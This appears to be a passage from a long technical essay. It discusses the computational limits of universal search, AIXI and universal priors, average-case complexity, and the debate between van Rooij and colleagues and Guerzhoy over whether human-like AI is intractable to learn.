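Universal search can waste a great deal of time on checking, and for some problems, such as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, checking is as hard as solving. The standard multiplication method takes about $2n^3$ operations, and Volker Strassen's method takes a number proportional to $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knows whether a method with about $n^2 \log n$ operations exists.

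Hutter's algorithm finds the faster method if there is one, provided that someone can prove that it works. The user supplies a slow program or a formal specification, and three processes then run side by side:

- One process, with a tenth of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the specified answer within a stated time.
- Another process, also with a tenth of the time, works out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
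- The third process, with the remaining 80%, runs whichever program currently has the lowest time limit.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \times (\text{time to compute } t_p(x)) + c_p$$

where $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit. The factor of five is small, and the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on x. But $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, because the first process has to go through all shorter proofs first. For a proof of only 1,000 bits it exceeds $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter called the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and presented his paper as a warning about statements that ignore constant factors.

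He used a similar idea to make AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable. A program can approximate its choices ever more closely but can never determine when the approximation is correct. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before it begins to act, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. At each decision it runs all of them and follows the one with the highest estimate.

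AIXItl does at least as well as any intelligent program that is at most $l$ bits long, takes at most $t$ steps per decision, and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. This comparison uses AIXItl's own measure, which ranks programs by the reward estimates that can be justified. Each decision takes about $t × 2^l$ steps, and the search for proofs takes far longer. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$.

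Hutter thought that AIXI had reduced the problem of artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". Looks and Goertzel would have agreed that computational questions remained, but their proposal focused on those questions. In practice, Hutter too recommended building in special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation.

### The invariance theorem

A universal prior still depends on a programming language, because the language determines which programs are short. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string x,

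$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program with the same output, so $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

Supporters of the universal prior consider the choice of language unimportant because this constant stays the same however much data arrives. A 1,000-bit interpreter makes almost no difference to the complexity of a gigabyte of text, and in Solomonoff induction it adds at most about 1,000 mistakes.

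In universal search, however, each extra bit doubles the search time. A 20-bit translation between languages makes the search about a million times slower, so a program that took 18 minutes to find would take 36 years. Most interpreters are far longer than 20 bits, which is less than three bytes. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the guarantee is only that the search will be at most about $10^{301}$ times slower, which is too weak to be useful.

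The theorem also gives no information about any single string, because for any string there is a general-purpose language in which one short instruction prints it. Looks and Goertzel's concern about representation therefore still applies to any agent with limited time to search.

### Bad priors for agents

The choice of representation can matter to an agent that acts, even one with unlimited computing power, although Looks and Goertzel had conceded that it would not. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, so an unlucky choice of language can make it behave very badly forever.

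Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built from any computable policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but never gives reward again once it deviates. The prior puts half of its weight on this world and a small amount on the ordinary universal mixture of worlds. It is still a universal prior because every computable world has some weight.

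An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against the punishing world, because that world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations until the agent deviates. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the ordinary mixture has 1% of the punishing world's weight. The agent then remains 99% sure that deviating would end all its rewards. Deviating has an expected value of less than 0.01, so the agent presses the left button for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never finds out that the right button might give a hundred times as much.

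A predictor does not have this problem, because the next digit arrives whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn about better ones. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of the digits right in a sequence prediction task, which is worse than guessing at random. (If AIXI cares only about its next reward, the threat has no effect and it predicts well.)

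Allowing only languages that have short interpreters for each other would not necessarily exclude such priors. In the example with 1%, the bad language can run programs of the ordinary language with seven extra bits. An interpreter for the bad language, written in the ordinary one, has to include a description of the policy, but that can also be short. Leike and Hutter object that this test only moves the problem to the choice of a reference language. Markus Müller had tried to find a natural choice of language by averaging over how easily languages simulate one another, but the average he was looking for does not exist.

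AIXI's other guarantee is also weak. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents still do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge about Earth. It argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language.

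More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet its guarantee by falling into a trap, because doing badly counts as optimal once no action can earn much reward.

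### Average-case time under the universal distribution

So far the universal prior has been a prior over explanations, but it can also describe which problems an agent expects to meet. This seems promising for program search, because the universal distribution puts most of its weight on simple strings, and simple problems might be easy to solve.

Li and Vitanyi proved that, for any algorithm that always stops, the average running time under the universal distribution is the same as the worst-case running time, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the size of the input.

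They illustrate this with Quicksort, a common method of sorting lists. The basic version takes the first item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group in the same way. On a shuffled list of a million items, this takes about 25 million comparisons. On an already sorted list, one of the two groups is always empty, and Quicksort needs 500 billion. Sorted lists are extremely rare among all possible orderings, but they have very short descriptions. The universal distribution therefore gives them so much weight that the average number of comparisons grows as $n^2$, like the worst case.

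The general proof uses the fact that an algorithm's slowest input of length n has a short description, consisting of the algorithm, the number n and a few extra lines. According to the blog post *When Average Case is the Worst Case* (2004), if the worst inputs are few, they have a short description and therefore a large weight.

Antunes presents Peter Bro Miltersen's version of the proof, which makes the constant easy to see. Let A be the algorithm and T(n) its longest running time on inputs of length n.

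1. Take any program that prints some string of length n.
2. Put a fixed piece of code in front of it. This code runs the program, measures the length of its output, runs A on every string of that length, and prints the first one on which A takes longest.
3. The new program prints the worst input of length n. If the added code has c bits, the new program has $2^{-c}$ times the weight of the old one.
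4. This works for every program that prints a string of length n. The worst input therefore has at least $2^{-c}$ of the total weight of all strings of length n.
5. A takes T(n) steps on the worst input, so

$$2^{-c}\,T(n) \leq \text{average time on inputs of length } n \leq T(n)$$

The added code contains A, but it does not contain n, so c is the same for all lengths.

The satisfiability solver described earlier is slow on only one input of each length $n$, where it takes $2^n$ steps. Under the universal distribution, that input has at least $2^{-c}$ of the weight at every length. If $c$ is 100, the solver's average running time on inputs of length 200 is at least $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$.

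It follows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on average under the universal distribution. Supporters of the universal prior therefore cannot rely on it to make hard problems easy on average. Assuming that real problems are simple is not enough to give Looks and Goertzel tractability either, because a problem can have a very short description and still be as hard as any of its size. In a footnote, they asked for a preference for programs that are faster as well as smaller, and the theorem shows why the assumption has to include speed.

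### How much the theorem proves

The constant $2^{-c}$ shrinks exponentially with the length of the algorithm. For a satisfiability solver with 100,000 bits of code (about 12 kilobytes), the theorem guarantees only that the average time is at least $2^{-100{,}000}$ times the worst-case time. Even if the worst case takes $2^n$ steps on $n$-bit inputs, this lower bound is less than one step when $n$ is below 100,000. For an algorithm whose worst case is polynomial, the general bound is useless in practice.

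The actual average can be much higher than this bound if the bad inputs also have a simpler description. For example, a sorted list can be a bad input for Quicksort, and a program can print one without containing a copy of Quicksort. Li and Vitanyi noted that the gap between average and worst case depends on how briefly one can describe the bad inputs.

Li and Vitanyi also argued that the universal distribution m is a better guide to practice than the uniform one. If inputs come from a simple computable distribution P, then P(x) is close to m(x) for most of the inputs that actually turn up. But an algorithm's average running time under P can still differ from its average under m, because the few exceptions may be the inputs on which it is slow, and P may give them little or no weight. Although m gives every input at least a fixed fraction of its weight under P, P need not give any weight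 to an input that is likely under m. An algorithm that is slow on average under m can therefore be fast on average for the problems an agent meets. Quicksort, for example, is fast on shuffled lists, which come from a simple computable distribution.

The universal distribution is also uncomputable, and the proof depends on descriptions that take an enormous time to carry out. A computer using the proof's method to print the worst input of length 200 has to run the algorithm on all $2^{200}$ inputs of that length. No physical process could carry out this description, even though it is short, so an agent would almost never encounter the input unless it also had a quicker description.

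Miltersen looked for distributions under which every polynomial-time algorithm has an average running time close to its worst case. Antunes reports that such a distribution can be computed in exponential time. None can be computed in polynomial time, provided the weights do not fall too quickly as inputs get longer.

### Universal distributions with a time limit

A more realistic prior counts only programs that finish in a reasonable time. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is some fixed polynomial. The time-bounded universal distribution $m^t$ gives x a weight of $2^{-K^t(x)}$.

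The difference between the two complexities is the string's computational depth:

$$\text{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x)$$

A deep string has a short description that takes a long time to carry out, and every fast description of it is much longer. A string of a million zeros has almost no depth because its shortest program is also fast. A string of a million coin tosses also has almost none, because printing stored digits is quick. The worst input in Li and Vitanyi's proof is deep unless it has some other pattern that is quick to print.

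With a time limit, an algorithm can be slow on deep inputs and still be fast on average. Antunes proved that an algorithm's running time is polynomial on average under $m^t$ if and only if it is at most

$$2^{O(\text{depth}^t(x))} \times (\text{a polynomial in the length of } x)$$

where O allows the depth to be multiplied by a constant. (The average here is the robust kind that complexity theorists use.) One half of the proof takes a single line. If an algorithm spends $2^{\text{depth}}$ steps on each input, its average time is

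$$\sum_x 2^{K^t(x)-K(x)} \times 2^{-K^t(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x)} \leq 1$$

Each extra bit of depth doubles the time the algorithm may take but halves the probability of the input. As the time limit goes to infinity, the depth of every string falls to zero, so no input may take more than polynomial time, as in Li and Vitanyi's result.

Sorted lists are bad inputs for basic Quicksort, but they are not deep, because a program can print one almost at once. A time limit on programs therefore does not help Quicksort. An algorithm that is fast on average under $m^t$ must be fast on random inputs and on inputs with obvious patterns. It can be slow only on deep inputs, whose patterns take a long time to compute.

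In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) connect this prior with samplable distributions, which an efficient algorithm can draw examples from. Their simple method for drawing problems picks a length at random, flips coins to write a program of at most that length, runs it for t steps, and keeps the output if it has the right length. It draws each string of length n with probability at least about $1/n^3$ times the string's weight under $m^t$. An actual computer can therefore work with the time-bounded distribution, unlike the original universal one.

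In the other direction, they proved that for every samplable distribution there is a polynomial time limit p such that $m^p$ gives each string at least as much weight, up to a polynomial factor. This result depends on the unproven assumption that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits may contain components that solve certain problems thought to be harder than those in NP.

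If the assumption is true, a usable distribution can replace the universal prior. A designer needs to know only how much time the efficient process that generates an agent's problems takes, not which process it is. Antunes and Fortnow also discuss a suggestion by Eric Allender that removes this requirement. It gives each string $x$ a weight of $2^{-Kt(x)}$, where $Kt$ is Levin's measure, which includes the running time. This single distribution covers all samplable ones under the same assumption, but Antunes and Fortnow did not know whether any efficient process could draw problems from a distribution like it.

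Under the same assumption, a yes-or-no problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial time limit, some algorithm solves it within the bound set by depth. Li and Vitanyi's proof does not rule out such algorithms for NP-complete problems, because the worst inputs in the proof may be too deep for any efficient process to produce. It is an open question whether efficient processes can produce hard problems in some other way. This question is closely tied to whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

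## The case that general intelligence is intractable to learn

Van Rooij and colleagues dispute the claim, common among AI companies, that AGI is inevitable and close. They argue that nobody can feasibly learn a human-like program from examples, and base this on a proof they call the Ingenia theorem, after the fictional engineer Dr. Ingenia.

### Tractable cognition

Van Rooij had earlier put forward the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that the mind performs only tractable computations. Brains are finite and people often have to respond within seconds, so they cannot be using a process that would take longer than a lifetime.

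The thesis gives psychologists a way to test theories. A theory can describe a mental ability as a problem by stating which output should follow from which input, without saying how the mind solves it. If no tractable method for that problem can exist, the theory needs revising. According to van Rooij and colleagues, this happens regularly. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt, 2024) gives an example from research on how languages evolve. Researchers simulate a chain of learners who each pick up a language from the one before, usually with no more than four words and four meanings. One class of these models is intractable and cannot work for an adult's vocabulary. If each word can either have or lack each meaning, there are 65,536 possible languages with four words and four meanings, and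 about $10^{30}$ with ten of each.

The more general an ability is, the harder it is to explain in a tractable way. Chess has a fixed board, a few kinds of pieces and a small set of rules. But a person who plays chess can also wonder why their opponent left the room angrily, and years later put the scene in a novel. This requires working out which of the things they know are relevant at the moment, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads the philosopher Jerry Fodor as arguing that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is intractable in general. A model can avoid the problem by considering only a fixed list of facts, but it stays narrow. Letting any belief bear on any question makes the model general, but it may then take far too long to run. Van Rooij and colleagues think that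 language, reasoning and perception are all general in this way.

Even if every human computation is tractable, the program behind it may be infeasible to find. The Ingenia theorem is about finding the program, and it allows that all the candidate programs may run in polynomial time.

### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like program from examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it. They make the job much easier than it is in reality. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from the true distribution of human behaviour, use any learning method that exists or ever will, and rely on a guarantee that a good enough program exists. Real engineers mostly work with text from the internet that has lost its context.

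Formally, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation s. D is the distribution of the examples, and K is the largest program that fits in the engineer's memory. The programming language must be able to express at least something like simple neural networks or logical circuits. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of length at most K that satisfies

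$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the score of a random guess, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The learning method only needs to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some polynomial in n. For example, suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, one of which is human-like. If n is 100 and both ε and δ are 1/n, the program has to be right 51% of the time, and the method may fail to produce such a program in 99 attempts out of 100.

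Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately require only that the program do slightly better than guessing. If even that is infeasible, then producing a program that really behaves like a person must be infeasible too.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x has n bits and y is a single bit. They also get a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

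- Some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of size at most k, even with unlimited running time, is right with a probability of more than $1/2 + 2^{-n^{0.9}}$. (Any constant exponent below 1 can replace the 0.9.)

The task is to tell these two cases apart. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, even though for n = 100 a program is right every time in one case and the best program in the other beats a coin toss by about one part in $10^{19}$. The proof settled a question that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised some thirty years earlier.

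Hirahara built examples and hid their answers with a kind of encryption that uses random functions as keys. To predict the answers, a program has to contain enough of the keys, and a short program has room for only a few. He arranged the encryption so that deciding whether a few keys are enough is NP-hard.

Now suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

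1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

With the numbers above, if a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a 1% chance of producing a program that is right at least 51% of the time, so the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. Testing each program on 300,000 fresh examples reliably distinguishes 51% from 50%, and the whole procedure takes 150 million tests. If no program beats chance, the scores stay near 50%.

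The number of tests grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Therefore M cannot exist, provided that the conjecture P ≠ NP also holds for randomized algorithms.

### The size limit in the hard cases

Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples in his construction is easy. Whenever a perfect short program exists, it computes a parity, meaning it checks whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are 1. Each example then gives one equation about which bits count, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations. If x has 1,000 bits, about 7,000 examples are enough to find a rule that is almost certainly right at least 90% of the time. It is hard to find out whether a much shorter program could do the same.

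A parity rule for 1,000 input bits takes at most 1,000 bits to write down, one per input, plus a few lines of fixed code. A learner with room for that many bits can solve all of Hirahara's cases. The hard cases therefore require a program shorter than the description of a single situation, or at most slightly longer.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the engineer's total memory and mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. An engineer with that much memory does not face one of Hirahara's hard cases unless the situations are also enormous. Showing that learning is hard when the learner may return any efficient program would require a different result. According to Hirahara, it is still open whether that kind of learning is NP-hard, and there are known obstacles to proving it. It is hard if certain cryptographic assumptions are true.

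The theorem still holds for AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues define it, because their definition covers every K. But it gives engineers much less reason to worry than it seems to, since they can usually buy more memory.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems do not approximate human behaviour. They argue that engineers made these systems in a feasible amount of time, so the engineers cannot have solved an intractable problem. The systems must therefore be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look. Van Rooij and colleagues call the systems decoys and expect that strict tests will always reveal how they differ from humans. The tests they cite are from 2023 or earlier.

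The argument also rules out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably learn each ability and tractably join the results, they would have a tractable way to learn the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues still want psychologists to use computational ideas, but they object to "makeism", their name for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest argued that people build AI systems in months or years rather than millennia, so these systems cannot realistically have the general abilities that humans have. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, quotes a comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Like the tables, a system could predict human behaviour perfectly and still explain nothing about it, so this comparison does not depend on the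 theorem.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails because D means two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviour. In the proof, D can be any samplable distribution. (Guerzhoy works at the University of Toronto. The journal version of his paper, with "intractable" instead of "impossible" in its title, came out in 2026.)

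The reduction feeds M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on them, in which case the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if M can learn from every samplable distribution. Guerzhoy writes that "AI-by-Learning" is then the wrong name, because the problem is to learn any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such functions are not learnable.

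He shows the consequences with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If one replaces human behaviour in the proof with the correct labels for these photographs, every step stays the same, and the proof would establish that no program can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do this well in 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey, which is obviously easy, so it isn't enough to reply that the three researchers solved an intractable problem.

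Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulae are easy. For example, a fast method always works if every condition in the formula involves at most two variables. To show that a particular formula is hard, one has to examine that formula.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has better data and an easier goal than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the task easier, but that requiring a method that works on every samplable distribution may make it harder. To establish the lower bound, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning from people is at least as hard as finding such a method.

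He says only that nobody has proved AGI to be intractable. He does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

The theorem still matters to the dispute about program search because, if the usual assumptions hold, no efficient learner can find a short enough program for every samplable distribution that has one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that one efficient learner could serve for all computable problems, as a universal prior does when computation is unlimited. Looks and Goertzel already expected to need assumptions about the problems an agent will meet, so the theorem doesn't conflict with their view.

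### Obstacles to repairing the proof

Guerzhoy discusses three obstacles for anyone who wants to prove the original claim.

**Defining human-like behaviour.** Proving a theorem about the human distribution requires a mathematical description of it. Guerzhoy points out that this distribution has much structure. Photographs of natural scenes have regular patterns, and people who play chess mostly make legal moves. Requiring the distribution to be samplable does not capture this structure, since an efficient program can also produce gibberish that no person would write. One could try to prove that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for the theorem to apply, but van Rooij and colleagues have not done so.

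The formal definition of success is also too easy to meet when D really is the human distribution. Suppose a situation is a question and a behaviour can be any string of 1,000 bits. Almost none of these strings is something a person would say, so a random guess scores close to zero. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question would give a human-like reply in many situations and pass the test easily. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems fail even this standard is therefore hard to believe. A stricter standard would exclude the program, but they would still have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn by that standard.

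**Finding a hard part of human behaviour.** People can follow instructions, so one might argue that they can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the data might include their notes, which would make learning easier.

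Leaving the notes out can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. Someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad (a secret random key used only once) produces text that no learner can predict without the key. But nobody would count the learner's failure to predict that text as a failure to imitate human thought. Guerzhoy adds that people may only carry out algorithms that are known or close to known ones. If the training data contained code for all of them, learning would probably be tractable. A repaired proof would therefore have to be about a part of human behaviour that is both hard to learn and worth learning.

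The no-free-lunch theorems allow a particular learner to suit a particular problem very well. The network that did so well on ImageNet was convolutional, which means it looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This inductive bias suits photographs. Some other bias might suit human behaviour, even if a blind search for the right program would be hopeless. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find such a bias, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

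This point explains why a result about all distributions might not carry over to one of them. It does not identify a separate error in the proof, which already allows any learning method. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, gives a more cautious version of the theorem in its account of a talk by van Rooij, stating that learning a model of human thought from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy would also want to allow for assumptions about the data.

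### What growth rates leave open

The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* rejects complexity arguments of this kind. It claims complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI systems or people can do, because its results mainly concern how deterministic and fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit.

Part of this does not apply to the Ingenia theorem, which also covers randomized methods and methods that usually fail. But the objection about growth without limit is a good one. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning at human scale would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, and NP-hardness does not imply this. Even if no polynomial-time method exists, the fastest method might need $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is less than exponential. Some exponential methods are also fast at realistic sizes. One that takes $2^{n/1000}$ steps needs only about a thousand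 steps when n is 10,000. To show that human-level learning is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate the time and data it requires at the relevant size, and the theorem does not provide that estimate.

An AI system also does not need a fully general method to match people, because people presumably cannot solve every case of an NP-hard problem either.

### The burden of proof

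Van Rooij and colleagues have a good answer to people who call AGI inevitable. They point out that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must show that a tractable method exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy's critique does not provide such a method. Anyone who relies on human behaviour being an easy special case should be able to say what makes it easy.

The structure in human behaviour helps a learner only if the learner can exploit it with the time and memory it has. Pointing out that structure exists is not enough, because the examples in Hirahara's construction have plenty of it too. When a perfect program exists, a simple parity rule predicts all the answers. Looks and Goertzel left P undefined, so they also need to describe structure that a learner can exploit.

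This demand is much weaker against someone who says only that learning might succeed. The researchers who trained the 2012 network had no theorem about the distribution of photographs, but they tested it on pictures it had not seen. Tests like this can show that a learner has succeeded on one distribution even if nobody can explain why.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also tries to turn the argument into a reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced people. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He considers it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident.

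The argument counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broadest claim, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable. It counts less against the theorem, which is about learning from examples of behaviour. Evolution's feedback came from survival and reproduction, over billions of years and in enormous numbers of organisms, rather than from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy's two options also leave out a possibility that his own critique depends on, which is that P ≠ NP and producing minds is intractable in general, but the case evolution faced on Earth was one of the easier ones.

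## Whether averaging over problems removes the hardness

Some NP-hard problems are easy on typical inputs. The Hamiltonian path problem is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. It is NP-complete, but Hirahara (2021) notes in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* that algorithms can solve it on random networks in linear time on average. If program search is also easy on typical inputs, Looks and Goertzel can accept the worst-case results, including the Ingenia theorem, and still expect an agent to find the programs it needs. Whether it is depends on what "fast on average" means and on which problem distributions the agent may face.

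### Levin's definition

The obvious definition requires the mean running time to be polynomial. The satisfiability solver described earlier has a small mean, even though it takes $2^n$ steps on one input of each length instead of the usual $n^2$. A simpler type of computer might square every running time. For n = 50, the bad input would then take $2^{100}$ steps and, even with a probability of $2^{-50}$, add about $10^{15}$ steps to the mean. By this definition, the solver is fast on the old computer and slow on the new one, even though the same single input causes the trouble on both.

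The median has the opposite fault, since it can stay small even when an algorithm is slow on many inputs. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on two thirds of its inputs and $2^n$ steps on the rest has a polynomial median running time, but Bogdanov and Trevisan object that nobody would call it efficient.

Levin's solution was to average a small power of the running time. Let $t(x)$ be the running time on input x, and let $D_n$ be the distribution of inputs of size n. An algorithm is polynomial on average if there is some ε > 0 for which

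$$E_{x \sim D_n}\left[t(x)^{\varepsilon}\right] = O(n)$$

On the simpler computer, the solver takes $n^4$ steps on almost every input, so with ε = 1/4 each of these inputs counts as n. The bad input counts as $2^{n/2}$ but has probability $2^{-n}$, so it adds almost nothing to the average. The solver passes on both computers. The algorithm that is slow on a third of its inputs fails for every ε, because $2^{\varepsilon n}/3$ still grows exponentially.

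An equivalent condition is that for some polynomial p and some ε > 0, every time T satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}\left[t(x) \geq T\right] \leq \frac{p(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}}$$

Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), explains this as a contest between a person who sets problems and a person who solves them. If ε is 1/2 and we ignore p(n), the setter has to draw about a thousand problems to find one that takes the solver a million steps. The setter has to work harder to make the solver work harder, and gains at most a polynomial advantage.

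Levin's definition requires the algorithm to be right every time. A weaker definition allows wrong answers on a small share of inputs, which can make a problem much easier. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, mention random formulae with n variables and 1,000n conditions, each on three variables. Such a formula almost never has a satisfying setting, so an algorithm that answers "no" without reading the formula is nearly always right. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm can solve most of these formulae without ever giving a wrong answer.

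### Samplable distributions and complete problems

A distributional problem is a problem together with a distribution over its inputs. Li and Vitanyi proved that under the universal distribution the average case is as bad as the worst, so the theory has to exclude some distributions. Researchers usually require the distribution to be samplable. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution found in nature should meet this requirement, because whatever process produces the problems finishes in a reasonable time.

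Levin also defined a way to compare distributional problems. An ordinary reduction translates each input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. Levin also required that likely inputs not become very unlikely ones, because a solver that is fast on average may be slow on those. A problem is complete on average if all NP problems with distributions of a certain kind reduce to it in this way.

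Bogdanov and Trevisan's example is bounded halting. Given a checking program, a string and a time limit, the problem is to decide whether some proposed solution makes the program accept the string within the limit. If an algorithm solves this fast on average when the program and the string are chosen by coin flips, then every NP problem is easy on average under every distribution whose cumulative probabilities are easy to compute.

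The proof uses data compression. A good code represents an input of probability 1/1,024 in at most 11 bits, and coin flips produce any particular 11-bit string with probability 1/2,048, which is half the input's probability. The reduction therefore compresses the input and attaches a program that decompresses it and checks proposed solutions. Likely inputs of the original problem become likely inputs of bounded halting, however uneven the original distribution.

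Some samplable distributions produce strings that no efficient method can compress well, at least if cryptography is possible. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, handled these with randomized codes. They proved that if all NP problems are easy on average for uniformly random inputs, they are also easy on average for every samplable distribution. An elaborate way of generating problems can therefore produce ones that are hard on average only if uniformly random generation can too.

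This still leaves open whether the problems an agent meets are among the hard ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledged that the theory had yielded little about natural problems with natural distributions. Its complete problems have simple distributions but are artificial, and familiar problems such as satisfiability can be proved hard only under very unnatural distributions.

### Short programs that no efficient search finds

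If one-way functions exist, a problem distribution can have most of the properties that Looks and Goertzel wanted and still be too hard for any efficient searcher. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function because it is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard for an ordinary computer to invert. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is at least as hard, but all complexity-based cryptography depends on their existence.

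Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions $g_s$, one for each secret key $s$. Anyone with the key can compute $g_s(x)$ quickly. An observer without the key cannot tell $g_s$ from a function whose values are coin tosses, even after asking for its values at as many inputs as they have time for.

The best-known construction, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, uses a generator that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. The program for $g_s(x)$ starts with the key $s$ and reads x one bit at a time. For each bit, it applies the generator to its current string, then keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 and the right half if the bit is 1. It outputs the first bit of the final string.

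Suppose someone creates each of an agent's problems by picking a 128-bit key $s$ at random, computing $g_s$ on some random inputs, and showing the agent the results. The agent has to find a program that predicts $g_s$ on new inputs.

The distribution is samplable, because generating a problem takes only coin flips and a short computation. If the code for g takes 10,000 bits, the code and key together take 10,128 bits. A size limit of 10,128 bits therefore gives 100% coverage with no error, and all the programs are fast. With a special instruction for g, each program would be little longer than its key.

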